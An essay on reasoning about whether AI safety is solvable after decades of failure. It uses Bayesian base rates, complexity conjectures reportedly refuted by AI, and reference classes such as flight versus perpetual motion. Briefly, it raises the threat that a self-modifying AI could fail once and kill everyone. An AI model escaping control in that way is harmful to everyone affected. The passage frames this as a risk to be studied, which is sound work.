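Ellen asks where AI safety stands after two decades of work on a seemingly impossible problem. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be solvable or unsolvable, and that a solvable one has a 3% chance of being solved each year. The chance that a solvable problem would remain unsolved after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, whereas an unsolvable one is certain to remain unsolved. Twenty years without a solution therefore lower the probability that the problem is solvable from 50% to 0.54/(0.54 + 1), or about 35%. A hundred years would lower it to below 5%.

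Twenty years are weaker evidence if few people were trying. For about the first half of the period Ellen describes, at most a few dozen people worked on the problem full-time. If the yearly chance was 0.3% for the first ten years and 3% for the next ten, the probability falls only to 42%. Hisano and Sornette found their data consistent with mathematicians having about a 1% chance each year of settling a given conjecture, but warned that growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true rate. If the effort on an old problem grows by 2% a year, about half of all the work on it was done in the last 35 years.

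The calculation also assumes that a solvable problem must be fairly easy. Suppose instead that a problem is equally likely to be unsolvable, to have a 3% chance of being solved each year, or to have a 0.1% chance. After a century without success, there is a 51% probability that it is unsolvable, 46% that it is solvable but very hard, and about 2% that it is fairly easy. A long failure is therefore good evidence that a problem is not easy, but only weak evidence that it is impossible rather than very hard.

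AI has recently refuted three conjectured limits on computing: the 3SUM hypothesis, the APSP hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reproduces a document he wrote two years earlier about why people believed in them. His first reason for believing the 3SUM hypothesis was that "lots of people have worked on" the problem without success, and he gave similar reasons for the other two.

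The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three choices to come out a certain way. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method of solving these puzzles needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI published an algorithm in October 2026 that, for every such c, takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

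It had been reasonable to believe in these limits. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many researchers regarded one triangle problem, which is at least as hard as 3SUM and APSP, as among the most reliably hard in their field, and that "the evidence seemed good". But a problem can stay open for decades while little work is done on the right idea. Vassilevska Williams had already tried the approach that eventually worked, but the notes on those attempts had sat untouched since March 2023.

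Gasarch also mentions a fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers can't efficiently find even slightly better approximate answers to many problems. OpenAI's models proved it, so three of his four assumptions were disproved and one was proved. False limits are easier to settle than true ones because, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity (2018), showing that a problem is easy takes a single algorithm, while showing that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many. A count of settled cases will therefore contain too many false limits, so this one doesn't show that three quarters of such limits are false.

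Experts can also read the same failed attempts very differently. Most of them believe that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. In 2018 Ryan Williams gave a 20% chance that this belief is wrong, while Fortnow thought the chance was close to zero. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012), Barak warns against too much scepticism and tends to agree with Scott Aaronson that other sciences would by now have declared the belief a law of nature. Gasarch also holds the belief because a fast method for one of these problems would give fast methods for all of them, which he found more compelling than the failed attempts. He wished for a similar theorem about 3SUM, but there was none.

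Better tools can raise the chance of success even while past failures lower the chance that a solution exists. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the day in October when OpenAI released 372 major mathematical results. After that release, a constant yearly chance is a poor model for mathematics. In the first example, the chance of finding a solution in the first year was 1.5% (half of 3%). After twenty years without a solution, the problem is only 35% likely to be solvable. But if new tools raise the yearly chance for a solvable problem from 3% to 30%, the chance of finding a solution in the next year is about 11%.

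Something similar can happen without new tools. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, imagine a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen to 33%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%, because only one drawer is left. The searcher can work this out because they know how many drawers there are. Someone looking for a treatment for ageing has no list of all the possible methods, so another failure may not make the next attempt any more likely to succeed.

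People should sometimes keep searching even as the chance of success falls. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) consider a researcher who can invest in several projects, at most one of which can succeed. They show that if the search is worth starting, it is best to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never do so.

### Flight or perpetual motion

People who argue from the record have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases they compare the new one with. Remmelt accepts that safe AI could be like the flying machine, which seemed impossible and was only very hard, but thinks it might equally be "the perpetual motion machine of our time".

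The comparison between friendly AI and flight holds in several respects. No known law forbids friendly AI, just as none forbade aeroplanes. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and kind people show that a mind can care about others. Researchers can already influence how AI models behave, though unreliably, much as early experimenters could glide but not steer well.

Those who prefer the comparison with perpetual motion can point out that a friendly AI, like the machine in *Designing for perpetual control*, has to stay safe without outside help while it keeps changing itself. Proposed solutions have tended to uncover new problems, as new wheels did for the inventors of perpetual motion machines. People also chose this goal because they may need it, not because it looked feasible, so Ellen's claim that most problems anyone could specify are unsolvable has more force here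 than for an ordinary engineering project.

Optimists can compare ageing with smallpox and hepatitis C, which medicine has conquered, but each of those diseases is caused by a single virus, while ageing has many causes. Smallpox killed people for thousands of years before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and a few months of pills now cure most people with hepatitis C. If ageing consists of several kinds of damage, doctors might learn to treat them one by one.

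Pessimists can compare it with the philosopher's stone, which alchemists hoped would prolong life as well as make gold. Confident promoters have sold remedies for old age ever since. In 1889 the physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, aged 72, announced that injections of extracts from animal testicles had made him feel much younger. He died five years later. But the stone is an awkward example, because people did eventually turn other metals into gold, using nuclear reactions, which alchemists knew nothing about.

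Suppose goals like flight have a 60% chance of success within a century and goals like perpetual motion have none. Someone who thinks friendly AI is equally likely to belong to either class would put its chance of success at 30%. Someone who is 90% sure it belongs with flight would put it at 54%, and someone who is 90% sure it belongs with perpetual motion would put it at 6%. The record might supply the success rate for each class, but it can't be used to tell which class friendly AI belongs to.

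A more useful reference class would share the features that affect success, such as how many people have tried and whether they can try again. Otto Lilienthal made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, and the Wrights learned from his results. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 88%. Researchers on ageing can try again after a failed trial, but the first failure of an AI powerful enough to kill everyone might leave nobody to try again. None of the successes in the table had to come on the first try.
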